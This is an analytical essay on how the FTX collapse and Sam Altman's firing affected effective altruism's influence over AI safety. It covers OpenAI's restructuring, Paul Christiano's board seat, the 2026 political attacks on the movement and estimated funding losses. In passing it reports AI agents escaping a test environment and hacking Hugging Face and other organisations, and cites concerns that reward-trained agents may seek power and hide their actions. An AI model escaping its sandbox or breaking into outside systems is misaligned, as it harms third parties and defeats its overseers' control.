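Days after Sutskever and Leike left, the board created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Its first four members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman (OpenAI 2024), so Altman would help oversee himself. The committee later became more independent and more powerful. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined it and later replaced Taylor as chair. OpenAI described his research as mostly about AI safety and robustness. On 15 September 2024 the board gave the committee formal authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases its models.

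### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the charity's control altogether and turn the commercial subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, the charity would have become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit role in AI safety.

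The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where charities answer to the attorney general, who represents their beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control. That October the two officials let a revised plan go ahead, on conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

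The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group PBC. The table below lists the Foundation's main powers and their limits under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's conditions.

| What the Foundation can do | Limits |
|---|---|
| Appoint all of the company's directors | Almost all of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board |
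| Remove the company's directors | The agreements do not say that only the Foundation can do this |
| Block a sale of the company, a change to its mission, or most new shares that carry a vote on directors | This lasts only while the Foundation keeps its special "Class N" shares, which it can choose to give up |
| Halt the release of a model through the Safety and Security Committee, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it | The Foundation can change the committee's authority after notifying California's attorney general |

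The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to hand over control of the company.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI described the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Experts and advocates who spoke to CalMatters thought the charity was only nominally in control and that the company could end up making the decisions. The best reason to agree with them is that the boards overlap, and people who run both the Foundation and the company are unlikely to use the Foundation's powers against themselves. The committee's power to halt a release looks more useful than anything the directors had in 2023, when their main power was to fire the chief executive. Delaying a product is less likely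 to make employees threaten to quit, as 745 did after the firing.

The charity received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, while The Decoder reported that Microsoft got about 27%. Microsoft gained rights to technology OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, which the original contracts had withheld, and its returns are no longer capped. Some critics thought the charity had sold too cheaply. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the shares. The charity also has a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough.

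No court has decided whether the restructuring betrayed the charity's purpose. Musk raised the question in a lawsuit, but Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits because it found he had sued too late.

By the end of 2025, the Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. After Toner and McCauley left its board, altruists had no part in deciding how the Foundation spent its money until one joined the board in September 2026.

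### Paul Christiano joins the board

The new director was Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment research and a past adviser to Open Philanthropy. He joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Delaware had also required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Christiano joined about seven weeks before that deadline, so the condition may have helped him get the seat.

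In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated 9 September 2026, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano gave two reasons for his alarm. First, AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers. OpenAI has predicted that this could happen within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Those systems would then build better ones, and progress could become extremely fast. Second, companies train their AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Raj noted in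 *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano joined after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems in several incidents.

Christiano said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly when it sought a board seat in 2017. This time OpenAI treated the appointment as a choice of expert, and no grant came with the seat. Neither Christiano's statement nor the Foundation's announcement mentioned effective altruism.

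Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Because of the appointment, he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses an experienced evaluator.

It also gives altruists much less voting power than they had in 2023:

| Date | Directors of the charity | Directors with known ties to effective altruism |
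|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | 6 | Toner and McCauley |
| 22 November 2023 | 3 | None |
| March 2024 | 7 | None |
| After the October 2025 restructuring | 8 | None |
| September 2026 | 11, if nobody left that year | Christiano |

The 2025 figure comes from the list in OpenAI's *Our structure*. The September 2026 figure also includes Christiano and two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, that the two bankers were joining as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public in 2027.

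### Did altruists ever have control?

Some evidence suggests that the altruists had real power and wasted it. The directors did fire the head of the world's best-known AI company, and he needed several days, the support of nearly all the staff and Microsoft's help to return. OpenAI later tried to end the charity's control, which it would have had little reason to do if that control meant nothing. The directors could have avoided mistakes by checking their evidence, warning Microsoft, finding a new chief executive before dismissing the old one, and showing the staff why they had acted. If Murati had told her colleagues what she had told Sutskever, the letter might have had far fewer signatures.

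Other evidence suggests that the charity never had that power. Microsoft's licence, the computers and the share sale all existed before the firing, and a better announcement would not have changed them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks the charity's attempt to do so in November 2023, but its failure supports his conclusion.

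The second reading is closer to the truth about the firing of Altman. Better preparation would have improved the directors' chances, but they would still have needed many employees to go against their own financial interests and side with the board over a popular chief executive. The altruists also never controlled the board. They had two of its six votes, and Altman would have wanted his allies to fill the three vacancies.

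The altruists lost a say in decisions that would not have provoked a staff revolt. Had they stayed on the board, Toner and McCauley could have helped choose new directors, asked questions about the safety teams, and voted on the plan to end the charity's control. It is hard to know how much difference they would have made, since the attorneys general blocked the plan without them and Altman might have had a majority by then anyway.

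Anthropic, where several people close to the altruists have senior jobs, will face a similar test. It went public in November 2026. An independent trust can appoint most of its directors, and its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who would get to say no if the company's mission and its commercial interests conflicted.

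## How did opponents in industry and government use the two episodes?

Opponents of AI safety used FTX to argue that effective altruists were dishonest, or would excuse dishonesty in a good cause, and Altman's firing to argue that they were too reckless to run a company. Both arguments were common in November 2023. When the Trump administration turned against the movement in the autumn of 2026, its officials mostly repeated a complaint that predates both episodes, about who pays for AI safety work and how closely the people who do it are connected.

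### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, a month before OpenAI's board fired Altman, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits and trains policy fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, and that the rules altruists favoured would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Neither fear depended on FTX, and Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer had criticised the field's reliance on a few funders in 2021, when Bankman-Fried was still widely admired.

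The FTX collapse made complaints about effective altruists' influence more persuasive. Truthdig's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* came out soon after a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts. It presented FTX as the worst of many scandals that formed a pattern, and warned that the movement's worldview was starting to "infiltrate" the British government and the United Nations. The fraud is good evidence about Bankman-Fried and a reason to ask harder questions of the people who vouched for him, but it is very weak evidence about whether a policy adviser in London is right about AI.

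Opponents kept complaining about fellows after FTX had left the news. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, in the Washington Examiner, linked two Biden officials, Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, to Dustin Moskovitz's money. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, worth $124 million, at around the time the two men joined the administration in 2021. Buchanan went on to help restrict exports of top-end chips to China. The timing proves nothing about either man's motives. The Washington Examiner had already reported in November 2025 that a nonprofit linked to effective altruism had placed fellows in important government offices, much as Politico had reported two years earlier.

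### The week Altman was fired

In *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, published in Fortune three days after the firing, Roberts (2023) pointed out that for the second November running a celebrated start-up had fallen into crisis around a founder called Sam. He treated this as a funny coincidence, but thought the companies shared a link to effective altruism. At FTX, he wrote, the talk of altruism had been cover for robbing customers, while OpenAI's case was "more complicated". He still thought it a safe bet that the firing would make the movement even less popular.

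Roberts quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if the firing was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", then the board had "just torched $80B of value". "Decel" is the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow technology down. Accelerationists believe that building AI faster is the best thing anyone can do for humanity, and they call their view "effective accelerationism" to mock effective altruism. WilmerHale later found that concerns about safety had not caused the firing, so Armstrong's condition turned out to be mostly false.

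Accelerationists opposed the AI safety movement before the firing. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. The firing gave people who agreed with him an example of cautious directors nearly destroying the most successful AI company in the world.

In Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), Louise Matsakis called Altman's firing "the movement's second major crisis in a year" and argued that both crises came from insularity. She wrote that altruists seemed to be "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Bankman-Fried had surrounded himself with fellow altruists and ignored ordinary rules about risky investments, and OpenAI's directors had reportedly not thought they needed lawyers or communications advisers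 before they fired Altman.

This fits what WilmerHale found about the directors' haste. But insularity cannot be the whole explanation, because Sutskever and D'Angelo voted the same way as Toner and McCauley, and most of the evidence came from Murati. Semafor partly avoided this problem by counting D'Angelo as a third director with "deep ties" to the movement. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and expressed similar worries about AI. That standard is broad enough to include much of Silicon Valley. OpenAI had gone to the other extreme that September, telling a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

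Investors had given little thought to OpenAI's structure until it put their money at risk. A week before the firing, Vinod Khosla, whose firm was one of the first to back the commercial subsidiary, asked at a conference who "freaking cares" about structure if you're changing the world. That same month, Microsoft's president argued that OpenAI's status as a charity made it more trustworthy than Meta. A few days after the firing, Khosla and the other investors did not know what their shares were worth.

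Jaan Tallinn's reaction probably mattered more, because he had put millions of dollars into AI safety nonprofits and AI start-ups. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them. His point is awkward for Armstrong's side, because if a charity's board cannot restrain an AI company, the obvious alternative is the government. Toner and McCauley drew this conclusion in *The Economist* in May 2024, arguing that their experience showed AI companies could not govern themselves. Both sides of the argument about regulation could therefore use the board crisis.

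### From Sacramento to the White House

The first major fight was over SB 1047, a California bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and let the state sue them if they failed to. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit whose FTX money the bankruptcy estate had gone to court to trace. That made it easy for opponents to portray the bill as an effective altruist project.

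The main arguments against SB 1047 would have been the same without FTX. Companies and investors said the bill would hurt start-ups, discourage developers from releasing models openly and drive AI companies out of California. The legislature passed it anyway, less than two years after FTX failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. He mentioned neither FTX nor OpenAI's board. A year later he signed a narrower bill, also by Wiener, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. His approval of the second bill suggests that the altruists' reputation did not cause him to veto the first.

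David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, made the argument national. According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he described organisations tied to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher AI regulation. His complaint, as AFP reported it, is the same one that critics made in Politico in 2023. It concerns a well-funded network with a policy agenda and doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried's dishonesty.

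Sacks also had a policy to promote. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described how he and his colleague Sriram Krishnan had pushed for federal legislation to override state AI laws. Sacks left the White House in 2026 for a presidential advisory council on science and technology, months before the administration's worst attacks on the movement.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

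The attacks followed several alarming news stories about AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk broadly agreed with him. Trump called the warnings a hoax.

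In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican gives a critic's account of how effective altruism came under scrutiny. By this account, right-wing commentators on X suspected that Coxon's post, which had more than 170 million views, was part of a campaign. This led them to trace the money behind nonprofits such as METR, which tests how capable and dangerous advanced models are, and they kept finding the label "effective altruism".

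The Pentagon joined in on 15 September, when Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the call for a slowdown came from a deeply rooted and dystopian ideology. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 article on famine inspired the movement's founders, thinks this was the first public suggestion that effective altruism was behind Amodei's essay, as he writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. The department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. According to Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader reprinted from *The Economist*, the Pentagon also promised that America would "NEVER" be an effective-altruist country, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the philosophy "defective altruism".

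Michael's main argument was about lobbying. Mother Jones quoted him saying on Fox that the movement was spending more and more money in Washington, and that it was running "a coordinated campaign to scare people" into decisions that would benefit some of the established AI companies. His department also had a grievance against Anthropic, which in February had refused to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that operate without human involvement. Singer suggests that this refusal may be why the administration singled out Anthropic.

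Later in September, Axios obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. Singer says its title was, roughly, an opposition research file on effective altruism, and that the adviser described him as the movement's philosophical guide and dug up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects. Yáñez-Richards, writing for the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that the adviser attacked the movement as alarmist, "globalist" and sect-like. AFP quoted the memo's charge that altruists put "shrimp over families".

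The reference to shrimp comes from Rethink Priorities' published estimates of how much moral weight different animals deserve. DataRepublican read these as making 32 shrimp equal to one human, but acknowledged that Rethink Priorities is careful not to present the numbers as absolute measures of worth. None of the three accounts of the memo suggests that it used FTX or the OpenAI board as an argument.

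The *New York Post* ran two stories that month. As *Mother Jones* recounts them, the first described altruists as "woke elitists" and connected Amodei to the movement. The second was about the love life of Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and said little about his ideas. The *Post* passages that *Mother Jones* quotes mention neither episode.

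The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) used the *Post*'s reporting against METR. Anthropic had just announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked other organisations' systems. The Blaze argued that METR could not be independent, because it began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, Christiano had once shared a house with Amodei, and METR's chief executive had been close to the effective altruism movement at university. Again, the argument did not involve FTX.

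The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case, claiming to have found a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. It traced the people behind an open letter signed by 1,300 AI company employees, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Coxon's resignation, and found connections to effective altruism in all three.

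It cited FTX three times, each time to show that someone had been close to Bankman-Fried or his money:

- Page Hedley, who helped to organise the open letter, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the Future Fund.
- Redwood Research had also received Future Fund money.
- Redwood's founder had once dated Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the fraud.

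All three are weak. Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, more than a year after the Future Fund closed. Redwood was one of many organisations with FTX grants, and a former relationship does not show whether an investigation is accurate.

The Review's evidence about Coxon is better. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had supported the open letter, had reposted the thread. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) adds that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. Coxon clearly planned his announcement, and people who agreed with him probably knew about it in advance. But people who want the public to hear a warning usually plan it, and this evidence falls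 far short of showing that altruists had manipulated Amodei, Altman, Musk and much of Congress. The agents had in fact broken into Hugging Face, as OpenAI itself disclosed.

Some writers put FTX at the centre of their case. Strom (2026) used it against Anthropic in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the conservative site HotAir. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic, as neutral coverage such as The Standard's *Effective Altruism* also mentions, but his later conviction does not make the company's warnings false.

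Critics on the left relied on FTX more than the administration did. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) began its case against the movement with Bankman-Fried and warned that Anthropic's IPO would bring the movement billions more dollars. The New Republic argued in October that effective altruism gives very rich people permission to pursue wealth and power, and quoted Bankman-Fried's admission, after his company collapsed, that the altruism had been a cover. FTX is real evidence for this argument, which concerns what the idea of earning to give can excuse. Critics on the right mostly used FTX to make people look guilty by association.

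| Critic | Episode cited | Main charge |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, November 2023 | Both | The firing is a second embarrassment for the movement |
| Semafor, November 2023 | Both | Altruists ignore outside expertise |
| Emil Michael, September 2026 | Neither, in his reported remarks | Altruists spend heavily to frighten people into regulation |
| White House memo, September 2026 | Neither, in published accounts | The movement is alarmist, globalist and sect-like |
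| *New York Post*, September 2026 | Neither, in the passages Mother Jones quotes | Rich, "woke" altruists are behind the call for a slowdown |
| The Blaze, September 2026 | Neither | METR is not independent of Anthropic |
| The Stanford Review, autumn 2026 | FTX | Altruists organised the AI safety scare |
| Strom, September 2026 | FTX | Anthropic is Bankman-Fried's creation |
| Torres, September 2026 | FTX | The movement is a dangerous cult |
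| The New Republic, October 2026 | FTX | The movement's ideas excuse the pursuit of wealth and power |

Hardly anyone in 2026 cited the OpenAI board's firing of Altman, although it was the only time people linked to effective altruism had tried to remove the head of a leading AI company. One plausible reason is that the firing no longer suited the critics, because they were accusing effective altruists of working closely with the big AI companies and Altman was now endorsing Amodei's call to slow down.

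### Shared donors and personal ties

The critics' strongest argument is about money. According to the Stanford Review, Moskovitz's foundation Coefficient Giving is the main funder of the Forecasting Research Institute and one of the largest donors to Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours. Wilcox points out that Moskovitz also helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at the *Guardian* and other newsrooms. Once the fellows in Congress are included, a senator could hear about AI risk from a researcher, a forecaster, a reporter and a member of her own staff, and mistake them for four independent opinions, although the same donor had supported all four. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he may gain if rules favour that company.

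FTX's collapse mattered for a different reason than critics give. It removed one of effective altruism's two great fortunes and left AI safety even more dependent on Moskovitz, which made the complaint about concentrated funding more accurate.

Personal ties are a problem too. The Stanford Review reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who wrote the investigation into OpenAI's agents, is married to Paul Christiano. The investigation came out on 26 August, and two weeks later Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's charity. There is no sign that this connection affected the findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI. But auditors in most other industries would have to disclose such a connection, and readers of a safety investigation should expect the same.

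The Review found most of its connections in public sources: forum accounts, campaign finance records and Encode's own list of its funders. The open letter named the two nonprofits that had helped to organise it. If Wilcox is right that a communications firm worked behind the scenes on Coxon's interviews, "undisclosed" fairly describes that work, but not a network whose members have posted under their own names since 2014.

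The Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA*, reported a related charge that the movement, whose staff and donors were overwhelmingly Democratic, had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". Hiring lobbyists who are on good terms with the party in power is normal in Washington. It would be misleading only if the Republicans hired did not hold the views they were paid to promote.

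Some critics also complain that AI companies benefit from stoking fear of AI. The Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic Armageddon*, argued that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors, quoting a June essay in which he compared future AI systems to nuclear materials. Anthropic would probably cope with strict rules better than a small rival would. That is a reason to check Amodei's claims rather than reject them, and the complaint is unrelated to either episode. People made the same accusation against OpenAI in 2023, when Altman was asking Congress for regulation.

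### How altruists and others replied

Singer replied mostly by describing what the movement does. He wrote that donors had sent more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which GiveWell expects to save more than 340,000 lives. He also cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism, in which 61% would have put the movement's resources into the present suffering of humans and animals and 35% into longer-term causes. He has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction, and said he was not an "AI doomer", but he thought the danger was now close enough that this no longer mattered. He was alarmed that Trump had made AI safety a partisan issue.

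Singer did not mention FTX or OpenAI's board, and he had no need to, because the people he was answering had hardly used either episode. But he also did not respond to the complaint about concentrated funding. Even if most effective altruists care mainly about poverty, a handful of them could still fund much of AI safety.

Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that altruists could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity, and said effective altruism and AI safety were not the same thing, since global health had received much more money than AI for many years. That is a fair reply to the memo's author, who was attacking the whole movement, but like Singer's reply, it leaves out the money that does go to AI.

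Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He believed people were paying attention because effective altruism was now large enough to influence the world. Having no leader makes it harder to run a conspiracy, but it also leaves outsiders unsure whom to hold responsible.

*The Economist*, which has no stake in the movement, was the most balanced. It thought Trump's officials found it "easier to play the nerd than the ball", attacking effective altruists instead of answering their arguments, and noted that the altruists had been right about how fast AI would progress. It also agreed with critics that altruists' calculations can lead to strange conclusions and leave too little room for ordinary duties such as keeping promises or looking after family. It added that altruists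 probably sped up the race they now want to slow by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic, a criticism the Pentagon never made.

### Bills, appointments and partnerships

There is no good evidence that either episode caused altruists to lose a particular bill. SB 1047 is the most likely case, but Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing it. Altruists' opponents most wanted a federal override of state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against one version in July 2025, more than two years after FTX collapsed. FTX's failure also did not stop members of Congress from proposing new rules after the Hugging Face break-in. The Stanford Review itself noted that a Democrat and a Republican both introduced bills within two days of the disclosure.

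The administration attacked effective altruists while moving towards some of their policies. Axios, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models because some, such as Anthropic's Mythos, can find security flaws extremely quickly. The Washington Examiner reported that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Officials who want less regulation now have to argue with some of Trump's own supporters, which is perhaps why it suits them to blame effective altruists.

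Opponents also had little clear effect on appointments. In March 2024, staff at the US standards agency reportedly threatened to resign over plans to give Christiano a senior job in AI safety, because of his links to effective altruism. He got the job the next month and was still advising the government in September 2026, while the Pentagon was posting slogans against the movement. The only seats that altruists certainly lost were Toner's and McCauley's on OpenAI's board, which they lost in the settlement with Altman, before opponents had much time to use his firing against them.

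METR's work for Anthropic is the obvious test of whether partnerships suffered, and Anthropic said it might extend that work. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon did suffer, but the two fell out over surveillance and weapons. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* predicted that the administration would have to give way because the government and its suppliers already relied so heavily on Claude.

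Some losses would be much harder to detect, because an official who had read about FTX could decide not to hire a candidate with effective altruism on his CV, or not to return a phone call, without telling anyone why. CEA staff heard in 2023 that people in government were unusually worried about the scandal, so some of this probably happened. But nobody has named an official who turned altruists away because of FTX or the OpenAI board. In 2026 the movement's enemies in government had every reason to use both episodes, yet they mostly attacked it for being rich, well connected and afraid of AI.

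## How much of the lost influence was caused by the two shocks?

AI safety lost less money from FTX's collapse than effective altruists feared in November 2022. Much of the missing money had only been promised, by a company that couldn't afford to pay it, and by 2025 the AI boom had more than made up the difference. In the fight over OpenAI's board, effective altruists lost two seats whose influence was probably already shrinking. It is much harder to estimate how many people the FTX scandal kept from joining the movement, and that may turn out to be the bigger loss.

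### Three baselines for FTX

The size of a loss depends on the baseline, and there are three sensible ones for FTX.

In the first scenario, FTX stays solvent and Bankman-Fried keeps giving. Comparing actual events with this scenario gives by far the biggest loss. In the second, FTX never gives effective altruists any money, but Bankman-Fried is still a famous effective altruist when his company fails. This comparison isolates the harm from accepting his money and then losing it. In the third, FTX fails exactly as it did, but neither the company nor its founder has any connection to the movement. This removes the scandal as well as the money, so the comparison measures all the harm the connection caused.

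Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to eventually grant "tens of billions of dollars" to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. He admitted that this forecast was very wrong in hindsight. Dropping it cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future philanthropic spending on these risks by more than half.

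This baseline leaves out Bankman-Fried's misuse of customers' money. If FTX had left that money alone, it would probably have been a poorer company with less to give away. If it had kept using the money, it would probably have failed later, after more charities had hired staff because of its promises, and its estate would have had more grants to reclaim. Either way, AI safety would not have had reliable funding. The first baseline is therefore a good guide to what altruists expected but not to what they could have had.

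### A worked example, 2023 to 2026

The most useful record of actual spending for this example comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

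It did not give a figure for 2023. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses a narrower definition and puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending at about $46 million that year. The LessWrong version of the overview gives $63.6 million for 2024. If spending under the broader definition grew in the same proportion, Open Philanthropy spent about $120 million in 2023.

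The other assumptions are:

- Coefficient Giving spends the same amount under every baseline.
- Under the first baseline, the Future Fund gives $300 million a year in a cautious version and $1 billion a year, the top of its own stated range, in an ambitious one. A quarter goes to AI, which is between AI's 15% share of all the money the fund had approved by June 2022 and its 35% share of regrants.
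- Under the second, the only difference after 2022 is that AI grantees have nothing to return. McAleese estimated that the Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022. The example supposes that grantees paid back a fifth of this, about $6 million, all in 2023.
- Under the third, grantees also have nothing to return, and small donors are more generous because there is no scandal to put them off. McAleese's figures suggest that small donors gave AI safety roughly $6 million a year. The example supposes that they would have given a third more, or $2 million a year, which is close to what the 23% fall in donations to EA Funds implies.

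The cautious figure of $300 million is consistent with *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a late-2023 review that put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year compared with earlier expectations.

| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total | Loss against this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 120 | 168 | 351 | 1,000 | 1,639 | |
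| FTX solvent, cautious | 195 | 243 | 426 | 1,075 | 1,939 | 300 |
| FTX solvent, ambitious | 370 | 418 | 601 | 1,250 | 2,639 | 1,000 |
| FTX never funds altruists | 126 | 168 | 351 | 1,000 | 1,645 | 6 |
| FTX fails with no tie to the movement | 128 | 170 | 353 | 1,002 | 1,653 | 14 |

The second and third baselines also leave out the $32 million that AI safety received in 2022. With that money included, the field ended up about $26 million better off than if FTX had never funded altruists, and about $18 million better off than if there had been no connection. These sums are tiny and depend on guesses, but the choice of baseline affects them far more than any other number in the example.

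Two things could change the estimated loss a lot. FTX might not have survived even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. If its chance of survival was one in five, the expected loss under the first baseline would be $60 million to $200 million. But a solvent FTX would still own its stake in Anthropic, which was worth about $1.3 billion in spring 2024 and is presumably worth much more now. A quarter of the 2024 value would add $325 million.

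Third, the scandal may have scared off one very rich donor, which would matter more than losing all the small ones. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, in late 2023 users of the forecasting site Manifold put the chance at 45% that, before the end of 2024, a new donor would start giving longtermist causes at least $50 million a year. If the FTX collapse kept one such donor away from AI safety for four years, the loss under the third baseline would rise from $14 million to $214 million. Nobody has identified such a donor, but people who decide not to give rarely announce it.

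### Why 2023 and 2024 mattered most

A dollar was worth more to AI safety in 2023 than in 2026, because the field had less money. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy assumes by default that returns to funding are logarithmic, so an extra dollar does half as much good in a field with twice the money. On that assumption, each year's harm is the logarithm of the ratio of the money the field would have had to the money it did have. In the cautious version of the first baseline, this is 0.49 in 2023, 0.37 in 2024, 0.19 in 2025 and 0.07 in 2026. About three-quarters of the harm falls in the first two years, although the field is missing $75 million in every year.

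People in the field noticed the shortage of money. In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they were short of good projects, but that within a month or two they had become short of money instead. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund planning to give away $5 million, got about 600 applications. McAleese projected that the movement's main funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022, though *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* questioned this projection because it seemed to leave out some of Open Philanthropy's expected grants.

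Other funders covered part of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, gave roughly $18 million in 2022 and expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023.

AI safety was also short of grantmakers. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was making grants for technical AI safety, and she said its AI teams were too understaffed to evaluate every plausible grant. The Future Fund's regrantors had eased this problem, so when the fund collapsed, the field lost grantmakers as well as money. Open Philanthropy didn't catch up until 2025. That year its technical team invited proposals on a list of research topics and more than tripled its giving, to $157 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

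### Other things that went wrong

By March 2024 Open Philanthropy's assets had recovered about half of their 2022 losses. Berger argued that the losses should have hurt AI safety less than global health. Many global health grants are about equally good and only just meet Open Philanthropy's standard for funding, so raising the standard slightly rules out many of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more in quality, so the same change rules out fewer. If he is right, the higher standard that Open Philanthropy set for AI safety grants was probably due more to FTX's collapse than to the fall in Meta's share price.

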